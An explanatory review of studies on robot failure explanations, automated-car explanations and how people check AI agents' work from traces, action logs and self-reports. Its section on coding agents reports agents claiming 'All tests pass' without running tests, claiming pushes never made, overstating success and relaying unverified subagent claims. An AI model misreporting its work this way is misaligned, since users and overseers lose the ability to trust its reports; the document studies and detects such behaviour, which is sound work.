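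In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 recorded robot attempts, collected from 14 sources, had succeeded. They scored balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. *Guardian* (2025), whose developers trained it specifically on robot failures and reported state-of-the-art results on three other benchmarks, scored 0.63. None of the 13 models scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in.

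The test did not include the newest frontier models, which may do better. It also covered only whether the robot had failed, which is an easier question than why. A model that classes the peg as in place when it isn't cannot explain the failure. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. They also often produced longer reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones, so a long justification from such a model is no reason to believe it.

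Sometimes the log doesn't contain the cause of a failure. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while it pushes a door with the other. The door opens only if both hands act at the same time and the push is strong enough. The force needed varies from one attempt to the next, and no sensor measures it.

Suppose the hand with the key is late. The log records how hard the other hand pushed and that the push ended before the key turned, but not whether that push would have opened the door with better timing. The researchers calculated that no passive reading of the sensors could answer this better than chance. "The key hand was late" would be true but might be only half of the cause.

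They also measured how this affected repairs. Of 386 attempts in which the door stayed shut, 119 had failed for both reasons. A system that named a single cause and corrected it repaired 211 of the 386 within two tries. A simpler policy checked only whether the hands had acted together, made the matching correction, and corrected both timing and force if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a system that knew the true cause, although it needed the second try more often. This supports the underwater vehicle study's suggestion that a robot should mention every cause it can't rule out.

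A model's stated cause may not reflect the information it has. Bonin and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL 8B, a fairly small vision-language model, two images from each attempt and asked in three different ways whether a particular hand had been late. The model's answers separated the cases almost perfectly with one wording but did no better than chance with another. Yet a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity identified the late hand with very high accuracy. The study covered one model on one simulated task, so the gap between a model's information and its answers may be smaller elsewhere.

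Researchers differ in how far they trust such answers. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests frontier models on robot tasks, each model that ends its own attempt reports what information would have helped at the start. The paper treats these comments as hypotheses that may not give the true cause. *Breaking the Average* (2026) asks a robot's control model why it acted as it did and labels the reply the root cause, assuming that the model has the right physical knowledge but failed to use it. Given the door experiment, treating the answers as hypotheses looks much safer.

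Fixed rules avoid the problem of wording. *HumanCLAW* (2026), a test of models that control a simulated human body, replays the log of each failed attempt through a list of rules and assigns the first cause that fits. Anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same result. But when an attempt fits two rules, the order of the list decides which one cause it gets, much as the search order did for the cubes.

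### Cars that drive correctly and explain wrongly

None of these experiments shows how people react to a wrong explanation when the system has done its job properly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied this with simulated automated cars. The car always drove correctly and legally, and only its explanations varied. Take a scene in which it brakes for a pedestrian:

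| Explanation | What the car told its passengers, reworded |
|---|---|
| Correct | It is braking because a pedestrian is crossing. |
| Wrong reason ("why" error) | It is braking because a cyclist is crossing. |
| Wrong action and reason ("what" and "why" error) | It is merging right because a cyclist is crossing. |

The *why* in these messages is the task context and the *what* is the current action. There was no action history.

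The 232 participants lived in the United States and had an average age of 23.6. Many were probably students, since the researchers recruited partly through a university participant pool. Each person watched nine driving scenes, in random order, with all three versions of the explanation. The car spoke the explanation and displayed it on the dashboard. After each video, people gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control. The researchers dropped three scenes in which the driving turned out to be imperfect and analyzed the remaining 24.

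| Outcome | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between columns was significant (p < 0.001). The choice measured something closer to intention than to reliance, the term Kaufman and colleagues use, because nobody was in a moving car.

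The drop in confidence in the driving surprised the researchers because the driving was identical. But it may have been reasonable, since a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misidentified what is in front of it, and might react badly next time. Passengers had no way to tell how the car produced its explanations. If an explanation comes from the same perception system that steers, the error is a real warning, but if a separate language model writes it afterwards, the driving may be fine.

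The experiment's design probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on the road, because participants saw each scene three times with contradictory explanations, at least two of which had to be wrong. The effect also seems to have been limited to the videos. Participants' general trust in automated cars was about the same before and after the experiment, although afterward they felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions (p < 0.001).

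The researchers advise designers to get the action right before the reason, but their averages don't really support this order. Explanations that gave the wrong reason lowered comfort by 1.11 points and confidence in the driving by 1.48. When the explanations also misstated the action, the ratings fell by a further 0.77 and 0.84. The researchers didn't test a wrong action with a correct reason, which they considered implausible, so the study can't show which error is worse. Some participants commented that a wrong action bothered them more, but when asked directly, people rated the accuracy of the action and the reason as about equally important.

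Some errors described a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. These errors lowered satisfaction and confidence in the driving by almost half a point more than harmless ones did. The paper's discussion also includes comfort, but the difference in comfort was not significant (p = 0.07).

### Harm and difficulty

People also rated how risky each scene was and how hard it would be to drive. In scenes with a higher risk of harm, they were less comfortable relying on the car, less confident in its driving and less willing to let it drive. They were more willing to let it drive, however, when the scene was harder. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own ability in hard conditions. The effects of risk and difficulty are difficult to separate because the two ratings were closely related (r = 0.69) and there were only 24 scenes.

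A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes rated more harmful, and more in scenes rated more difficult. When the action was wrong as well, neither rating had a detectable effect on comfort. The researchers think a large enough error reduces comfort whatever the circumstances.

If comfort in the harmful scenes was already too low to fall much further, the same pattern should have been at least as strong when both parts of the explanation were wrong, but it wasn't. Designers would need better evidence than this to justify tailoring explanations to risk.

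### Errors that passengers could not have caught

The car study shows that people can judge a wrong explanation harshly when they can see that it is wrong, and almost anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. The study does not show that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation, because every version included one. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that cars should perhaps not give explanations unless those explanations are reliable.

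For many robot failures, people can't check the explanation this way. An operator far from an inspection robot can't see its battery level, and the owner of a household robot wasn't watching when it dropped the cup. If the robot gives a plausible but false cause, they may see nothing that contradicts it. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and others in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system.

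People who don't notice an error in an explanation might therefore feel as much comfort and trust as they would if it were correct. The harm would come later, when someone charges a battery that was already full or pushes the carton the wrong way. Satisfaction ratings can't reveal this, because a reader who believes the explanation has no reason to be dissatisfied.

The driving scenes could be adapted to test whether wrong explanations lower confidence in the driving because passengers notice the error. The car would brake for a pedestrian whom some passengers can see and others can't, because a parked van blocks their view. It would give both groups a cyclist as the reason. If confidence fell only among those with a clear view, noticing the error would explain the loss of confidence in the original study. The researchers would also have to ask the passengers whose view was blocked what they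 thought was behind the van.

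## Checking an AI agent's work from its action log and its own report

Passengers in the car study could compare each explanation with the road in front of them. People who use AI agents often can't check an explanation against what they saw, because they do something else while the agent works and usually come back after the task is finished. In a web-browsing or coding agent, a language model chooses a series of actions, such as opening a page, editing a file or running a command.

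The user can then read two accounts of the work. The *trace* shows the agent's actions step by step, with its stated reasons and sometimes screenshots. The *self-report* is the agent's closing message describing its work. The software around the agent also keeps an *action log*, a record of every action without commentary.

Checking an agent's work is harder than reading a failure explanation because the user must first find out whether there was a failure. The household robot stopped, so everyone knew something had gone wrong. An agent that makes a mistake often finishes anyway and presents the result as correct.

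### A ticket price that the agent guessed

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study concerned a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes:

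saving = 4 × cost of day tickets for one visit − cost of annual passes

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. An error of $5 in that price changes the answer by $20. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

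Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some checked only the final answer. Those who read the trace could still miss errors. In another task, a participant read that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. The history-only messages about robots at least listed steps that had happened.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

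The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. They could always open the full trace.

| Display | What it contains | What it could show for the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, joined by arrows | Find ticket prices → find pass prices → calculate the saving |
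| Citation | A short text that justifies the answer and outlines the process, with links to screenshots | The saving, linked to pictures of the prices |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements for a correct answer, and a list of the agent's assumptions | An unticked requirement to find the child's price, and the assumption that the family lives outside the state |

The flowchart is essentially an action history. The specification is closer to task context, because its assumptions help explain the answer. If the agent had taken the same steps but treated the family as residents, it would have reached a different figure.

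These are the results, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Display | Judged a wrong answer correctly | Judged a right answer correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

Differences between the tasks may explain why the specification looks much better than the flowchart, since each display had its own three tasks. One wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym near a city park offered early classes, which a reader might doubt whatever the display. The flowchart's wrong answers included a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which few people would spot at a glance. Participants also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full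 trace more often when using it, partly because some found it confusing. The extra reading may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

### Approving a reasonable process

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others accepted an answer because the display showed evidence for it, without making sure the evidence was sufficient.

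Checking the agent's process sometimes exposed errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, although the task required it. A list of steps can reveal this error because a step is missing. The guessed ticket price was an error within a step, and a flowchart step labeled only "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent found the price or invented it. An action history is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent skipped something, but poor evidence that it did each step properly.

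Plans can mislead people in a similar way. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan or step in while it carried the plan out. This helped them fix errors, but their trust still didn't match whether the task had succeeded. He and colleagues suspect that people trusted wrong plans because they sounded plausible. Taking part in the planning or execution also made people less confident in their decisions.

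### Adding requirements and assumptions

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added a specification that marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the plain trace and four with the improved display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval.

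| Outcome | Plain trace | Improved display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |
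| Seconds taken to catch an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |

The intervals are wide enough that the improved display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval was also calculated as if 22 judgements by at most 12 people were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

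The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the plain trace and nobody rejected with the improved one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, though those who caught an error did so somewhat faster with the improved display.

The confidence ratings suggest a further problem with the improved display. When people approved an answer after reading the plain trace, they were much less confident on average if it was wrong (3.64) than if it was right (5.05), so rechecking their least confident approvals would have caught a good share of the mistakes. With the improved display, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign of a mistake. There were only 11 wrong approvals with each display, so a larger study might not find the same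 pattern.

The improved display included context, unlike the history-only text in the inspection study, but people's confidence still rose in cases where they missed errors.

One likely reason is the source of the context. Robb and colleagues wrote true causes into their messages. The improved display took its statuses from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also think the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. An experiment could keep the layout and compare ticks based on the agent's trace with ticks based on an independent check. If only the first kind raised confidence when readers missed errors, the cause would be the source of the context rather than the checklist.

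Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. This may have made the difference in accuracy between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use, when people have less reason to be thorough.

### Showing the pages behind an answer

A display can also show the web pages the agent used instead of the agent's own account. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 traces and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, of which only three helped a person verify the answer. Their software opens the relevant pages live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If an agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the town's name in the search box and correct it.

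Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. Both versions included the step-by-step trace. Participants submitted a corrected answer if they thought the agent was wrong.

| Outcome | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75% | 82% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 61% (17 of 28) | 68% (19 of 28) |
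| Average time to a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were significant (p < 0.001 for both), but the overall difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). As with the improved display for Magentic-UI, people became faster and more confident without clearly becoming more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, because they could inspect the evidence directly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how confident people were when they were wrong, which would show whether it was. They saw some participants accept an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions, much like the people who approved a reasonable process.

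HANSEL does make one kind of failure obvious. An agent sometimes answers from what its language model learned in training without looking anything up. HANSEL then has no pages to show, so the user can see that nothing supports the answer.

### How much of the log a report mentions

Developers who use coding agents often read only the agent's own report of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with the action logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. The sessions come from the public SWE-chat collection and contain 355,942 actions.

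The researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, including reading, writing and executing a command. They could then compare the plan, the log and the report as sequences of types. Several of their measures use the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of types that occurs in the same order in two sequences, with gaps allowed.

- **Omission** is the share of the log that the report leaves out: 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log).
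- **Recoverability** is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. It is the F1 score between the numbers of actions of each type that the reader infers and the numbers in the log.
- **Divergence** is how far the agent departed from its plan: 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan.
- **Repair** is how much more the report resembles the plan than the log: LCS(report, plan) ÷ claims in the report − LCS(report, log) ÷ claims in the report.

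A small invented session shows how these work. R stands for reading, W for writing and E for executing a command.

| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the login code, change it, run the tests | R W E |
| Log | Run a text search, read four files, change the code, read it, change it again, read two files | E R R R R W R W R R |
| Report | Read the login code, fixed the bug, all tests pass | R W E |

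The agent never ran the tests. Its only command was the text search at the start.

- Omission: the first two claims each match one action, so it is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.
- Recoverability: the reader infers one action of each type. All three types occur in the log, so precision is 1 and recall is 3/10, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46.
- Divergence: the log contains R and then W, but no E after them, so it is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.
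- Repair: the report matches the plan completely and two-thirds of it matches the log, so it is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

Removing the false claim about the tests lowers repair to zero, as it should. But omission and recoverability don't measure whether a report is true. Omission stays at 0.80, and recoverability falls to 0.33 because the false claim happened to match the text search, which is also a command.

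In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about 9% of the actions on average. Average recoverability was 0.20. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code; omission differed by only 1.6 percentage points.

These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a claim that the agent updated seven files would get credit for one update. Four claims therefore leave out at least 93% of 59 actions, even if all four are accurate and well chosen. Recoverability has a similar ceiling, since a reader who correctly infers four of 59 actions scores only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13.

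A report can often leave out most of the log, because nobody needs to know about every file an agent opened. But it should include what the developer needs, such as a failed test. The omission measure counts every action equally, so it doesn't show whether the report left out something important.

A language model reconstructed the logs, with instructions not to add actions merely because an agent would plausibly have taken them. People might recover more, because a developer who reads that an agent changed a file can infer that it probably read the file first. They might also infer actions that never happened, such as a test run, and the study can't show how often they would do this or how sure they would be.

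### Reports that lean towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate repair for 2,327 sessions. The median was zero and 39% of values were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair was higher in sessions where execution departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and controlling for the lengths of the three records barely changed this relationship. They conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report moves back towards it.

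Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair can't be above zero. The more of the plan is missing from the log, the higher repair can go. Some correlation would therefore appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

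The researchers could estimate how much the reports are biased towards their own sessions' plans by pairing each session with a report from a different one and recalculating repair. If the correlation fell sharply, that would indicate the bias is real. The paper does not include this check, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that positive repair also doesn't mean a report is false. An agent might run its tests early and mention them last because the plan listed them last. The measure is best treated as a hint about which claims to check, namely planned steps that are in the report but may be missing from the log.

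### "All tests pass"

In one of the real reports, the agent claimed "All tests pass." Its log contained 12 actions, all of them file reads or text searches through the test files, so it had never run the tests. In another report, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. The tests might have passed if run, and the changes might have reached the repository, but in both cases the agent had done nothing that could justify its claim.

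The study can't show how common such claims are. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, for example by looking for a file name, and a language model judged most of the rest. The researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 56% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model found support for 67% of the claims, while the researchers found support for 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly draw no conclusions from the overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support.

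Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled sessions from the same collection and checked 435 reports against the records, with one researcher annotating and another verifying. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The developers sampled had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may be different inside companies.

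Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Sorting out a problem took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. In many cases the agent had done real work:

| Claim in the report | What the agent had done | Why the claim was wrong |
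|---|---|---|
| The task was done | Passed 225 tests and pushed the changes | The changes went to the wrong repository |
| The new version was running and healthy | Pushed a fix and received a healthy status | The status belonged to the previous version |
| A plugin should start normally | Passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds | The test used a stand-in for the real program, and the user's next attempt hung |

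A developer who searched these logs for a test or a status check would find one and might feel reassured. But the log shows only that the agent ran the check, not that the check proves the agent's claim. For the same reason, reviewers of the web agent approved wrong answers that it had reached through a reasonable process.

An agent's report that all tests pass can be true and still be weak evidence that the software works if the agent wrote the tests itself. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents that add features to software in stages and used hidden tests to judge each stage. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Among agents at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when their own final test had passed, and 47.9% did when it had failed.

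Outright shortcuts may be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small coding jobs that each offered a shortcut that would make the work look finished. In 12 runs each, most set-ups never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. This is consistent with the 37%, because the jobs were short and the count left out other kinds of misreporting, such as overstating success without taking a shortcut.

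Model developers also look for such claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, to which it has delegated part of a task, without verifying them. The main agent's log might then show only its request and a confident reply, so the user would also need the subagent's log to check the claim.

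### Matching a claim to its evidence

Checking a report is more manageable when the reader starts from its claims instead of reading the log from the beginning. For a claim that a new version is running and healthy, the reader can go through these steps:

1. Find the action that could have established the claim. Pushing the fix doesn't count, but a status check does.
2. Read the result of that action in the log, not the agent's summary of it.
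3. Check that the result concerns the right thing. In the example, the status named an older version.
4. Compare the conditions of the check with the conditions in the claim. A start-up test with a stand-in program leaves the real start-up untested.

The "All tests pass" claim fails at the first step, while the claims in the table above fail at the third or fourth. Yang and colleagues recommend similar questions and suggest focusing on claims that affect what people merge, deploy or build on.

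Software can do some of this work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each with the log, guided by the types of error they had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims against the same model with a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| Measure | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false or unsupported claims it found | 60% | 87% |
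| Share of its alarms that were right | 79% | 91% |

This is far more encouraging than the kappa of 0.185, but the two studies used different models, procedures and ways of scoring, so no single difference explains the improvement. The annotations may also share some of the detector's errors. In one questionable alarm, FaithDetector flagged a report that an installation had created a certain file. The log showed that the installation, which normally creates that file, had succeeded, but no later step confirmed that the file existed.

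FaithDetector still missed about one in eight of the false or unsupported claims, and nobody has tested how its alarms affect the people who read them. A developer might take a report without alarms as proof that every claim is true, just as a row of green ticks may have reassured the reviewers of the web agent. A test with developers should therefore measure how confident they are in the false claims the detector misses, as well as count the ones it finds.

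## Writing and testing a failure explanation

FaithDetector checks claims that an agent has already made. Designers can also prevent some bad claims by deciding in advance what a failure message may say and testing the message on people before releasing it.

### Six steps for drafting a message

The earlier experiments support the following procedure, though not equally at every step:

| Step | Purpose | Support |
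|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the failed action | Shows where the task stopped | Mostly judgement. In the inspection study, this alone did not improve diagnoses |
| 2. Keep an earlier step only if it rules out a cause | Leaves out steps that may only make people feel informed | Judgement. Robb and colleagues found the risk, and Wang and colleagues found that a redundant action made explanations seem less useful, but nobody has tested this rule |
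| 3. State the cause and the evidence for it | Points to the remedy and gives people something to check | Strong for the cause, in the household, inspection and screw-picking experiments. Judgement for the evidence |
| 4. Say what the robot does not know | Tells people what they still have to find out | Some. In the simulated key-and-door task, allowing for two causes led to more repairs than naming one |
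| 5. Say what the person can do | Saves people from having to work out the remedy | Some. The most specific request that Khanna and colleagues tested worked best for place failures, but that message also gave the cause |
| 6. Offer more detail on request | Keeps the first message short | What people say they prefer |

A robot can state a cause only if its software can detect it, for example with the assumption checkers that LeMasurier and colleagues added.

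Repeating a vague message is a poor substitute for giving a specific one, so a robot that has to speak again should probably add detail. In Khanna and colleagues' study, a robot worked with participants to fill a shelf and repeated its message up to five times, at three-second intervals, if the person had not solved the problem. Even so, few of the people who heard only its shortest message about a place failure put the object where it belonged.

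### A delivery robot stopped at a door

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It opens automatic doors by sending a radio request, and each door's controller sends back a status. The robot has stopped at door 4. What it should tell people depends on what its records show:

| Situation | What the records show | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Cause known | The controller replied that the door was locked for the night | The robot can't get through door 4. The door's controller reports that it is locked until 7 a.m. Reception can unlock it, and the robot will then continue. Ask for details if you need them. |
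| Two causes possible | The door unlocked, opened 10 cm and stopped. The robot can't see behind it | The robot can't get through door 4. The door unlocked and opened 10 cm, then stopped. Something may be blocking it, its motor may have failed, or both. Please look behind the door. If nothing is there, call maintenance. Ask for details if you need them. |
| Cause unknown | The robot sent three requests and got no reply. The door stayed shut | The robot can't get through door 4. It sent three requests and got no reply. It can't tell whether the problem is in the door, the network or its own radio. Please try the door by hand. If it won't open, take the parcel from the robot. Ask for details if you need them. |

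When the cause could be either a blockage or a broken motor, the message includes the door's first 10 cm of movement because it rules out a lock and a lost request. The message omits the robot's trip from the mailroom because it doesn't rule out either of the two possible causes.

Some steps make a cause less likely without ruling it out. If the robot opened door 3 two minutes earlier, its radio was working then but could have broken since. The earlier opening would be useful to a technician, so it belongs in the details.

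Even the "known" cause depends on the controller's reading being correct, so the message includes the source of the information. That way, someone who finds the door unlocked will know which reading to doubt.

### Words that make a guess sound like a finding

Here is a poor draft for the case in which the cause is unknown:

*The robot left the mailroom, took the lift and successfully identified door 4. It could not complete the delivery because the door failed to respond. All other systems are working normally.*

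| Words | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "left the mailroom, took the lift" | These steps are true but do not explain the closed door | Leave them out |
| "successfully identified" | The software chose a label, but nobody checked that it was the right door | "stopped at door 4 on its map" |
| "because the door failed to respond" | This blames the door, although a broken radio in the robot would look the same | "The robot got no reply" |
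| "All other systems are working normally" | Like a coding agent's claim that all tests pass, this needs a check that could establish it | Name the checks the robot ran, or leave the sentence out |

The word "because" is risky when it introduces another description of the failure, as in the reactive messages that LeMasurier and colleagues tested. The robot in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) used "so" in a similar way when it told people that it had been unable to grasp a block and so would not be able to pick it up. Nobody seems to have tested the individual words in the table, so the corrections are a matter of judgement.

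Adding "probably" to a failure explanation may not do much either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by 0.19 to 0.36 of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty had no significant effect on their confidence. Telling people what to check, such as the space behind the door, is probably more useful.

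### What people say they want from a robot

The advice to keep messages short and offer more on request comes mainly from an online experiment by Han, Yanco and Phillips, in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*. Its 366 participants watched a video of a Baxter robot that had been asked to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, which the participants weren't told. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half the versions it also shook its head.

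People wanted an explanation in every version. They wanted it when the failure happened, and they wanted a concise summary, similar to one a person would give, with answers to a few follow-up questions. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the study 15 months later with the same number of participants. *Robot Explanations* (Han, 2021) adds that people wanted the robot to get their attention before explaining.

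Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, analysed the written answers from the experiment, counting 372 participants. The most common reasons for wanting an explanation were these:

| Reason | Participants |
|---|---|
| The robot did not do what they expected | 98 (26.3%) |
| To confirm that it would do the task, do it correctly, or was capable of it | 82 (22%) |
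| To understand the robot better | 53 (14.3%) |
| To fix the robot or get help for it | 43 (11.6%) |
| To correct something they had done themselves | 21 (5.6%) |

The answers were open-ended, so more people might have chosen repair from a list. Some participants took the robot's headshake for disobedience, which is a good reason to put the cause into words. When the robot did nothing, people wanted to know about its previous behaviour. That supports making the action history available, but doesn't show that the history would have helped them discover that the cup was out of reach.

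The robot in the videos never spoke, so people were describing explanations they imagined. Ngo and colleagues' 24 participants heard explanations while in a room with a real robot. Of these, 79% wanted the robot to get their attention before explaining, and 79% wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened. On average, they agreed that explanations should be concise and agreed more weakly that they should be very detailed. A short message with details on request could satisfy both preferences, though neither study tested whether it would help people diagnose failures.

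Software can also adapt the details to the reader. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to explain navigation failures from a robot's logs. A larger model, GPT-4o, then rewrote each explanation for experts or non-experts at three lengths. Scheltinga reports that the tailored versions were clearer and more suitable. But GPT-4o also had access to the log data, so it may have written better explanations regardless of the tailoring. All 17 people in the user study were roboticists, and they compared the original with the medium-length expert version, so the study can't show whether the non-expert versions help lay people.

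### Different information for users and investigators

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It sets levels separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are abbreviated versions of the levels for robots:

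| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
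| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels are not cumulative, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having an interactive manual. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group in the published standard, so the published wording may differ from the draft's.

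The draft has no separate levels for operators. In its example of a hospital cleaning robot, operators count as users and get an interactive guide. An operator who has to diagnose a distant robot probably needs more, such as an answer to "why" and a readable part of the log. The log for the robot at the door should include the trip from the mailroom, even though the message leaves it out, because an investigator may need it later.

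Compliance with the draft doesn't show that an explanation works. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of what a system did, but an assessor only has to check that the required feature is present. People might still misunderstand the system's answers. Winfield and colleagues themselves list overconfidence as an unsolved problem, citing an experiment in which tools for explaining a model made people too confident in it.

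### A test with something at stake

A test of the door messages could compare the new draft with an action-only message and with a filler message as long as the draft. It would work like this:

1. **Prepare the runs.** Record eight failures and four successes. Establish the cause of each failure without relying on the robot's explanation, and decide which remedies count as correct.
2. **Assign people to groups.** Each person reads one type of message throughout and gets no feedback until the end.
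3. **Ask before the message.** After each recording, people choose what happened, with "nothing went wrong" as an option, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.
4. **Ask again after it.** They read the message and answer both questions again.
5. **Let them act.** They choose a remedy, do nothing, or pay for an inspection that reveals the cause.
6. **Ask about the future.** At the end, they predict how many of the next ten deliveries will succeed, then rate their trust and satisfaction.

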